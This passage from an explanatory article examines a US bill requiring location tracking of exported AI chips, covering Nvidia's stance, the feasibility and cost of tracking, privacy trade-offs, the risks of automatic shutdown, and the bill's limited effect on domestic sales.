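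The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account. The prototype and Nvidia's own software both support Foster's claim that tracking is possible, but it is more reasonable to doubt that it would be reliable across millions of chips.

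Cost is a weak objection to location signals at the prices Avellar and Grunewald give, but a stronger objection to inspections. The effect on privacy depends on the design. A delay measurement reveals only that a chip is within several hundred kilometers of a landmark, while a registry reveals who owns the chip. Foreign customers may still dislike having an American company's servers contact their chips.

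The most serious security worry is automatic shutdown, because some designs disable a chip that fails its location check. Suppose that a chip that is where it should be fails one check in a thousand, the rate that Rajaraman and colleagues use. In a cluster of 16,000 such chips with hourly checks, about 16 would fail every hour, which could keep interrupting a large training job. A hacker who could trigger failures could stop a whole data center. The committee's text mainly requires verification, which doesn't need a shutdown.

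The bill would change less for domestic sales than its supporters might hope. The requirement covers chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country, and its inspections would take place at "the end-user's approved destination." A chip that Lenovo sells to a company in Texas has no approved destination. Nvidia doesn't know at the factory which chips will go abroad, so it would probably put the same software on all of them, and Hao Global's boards could then have reported their location, but nobody would have had a legal duty to check it.
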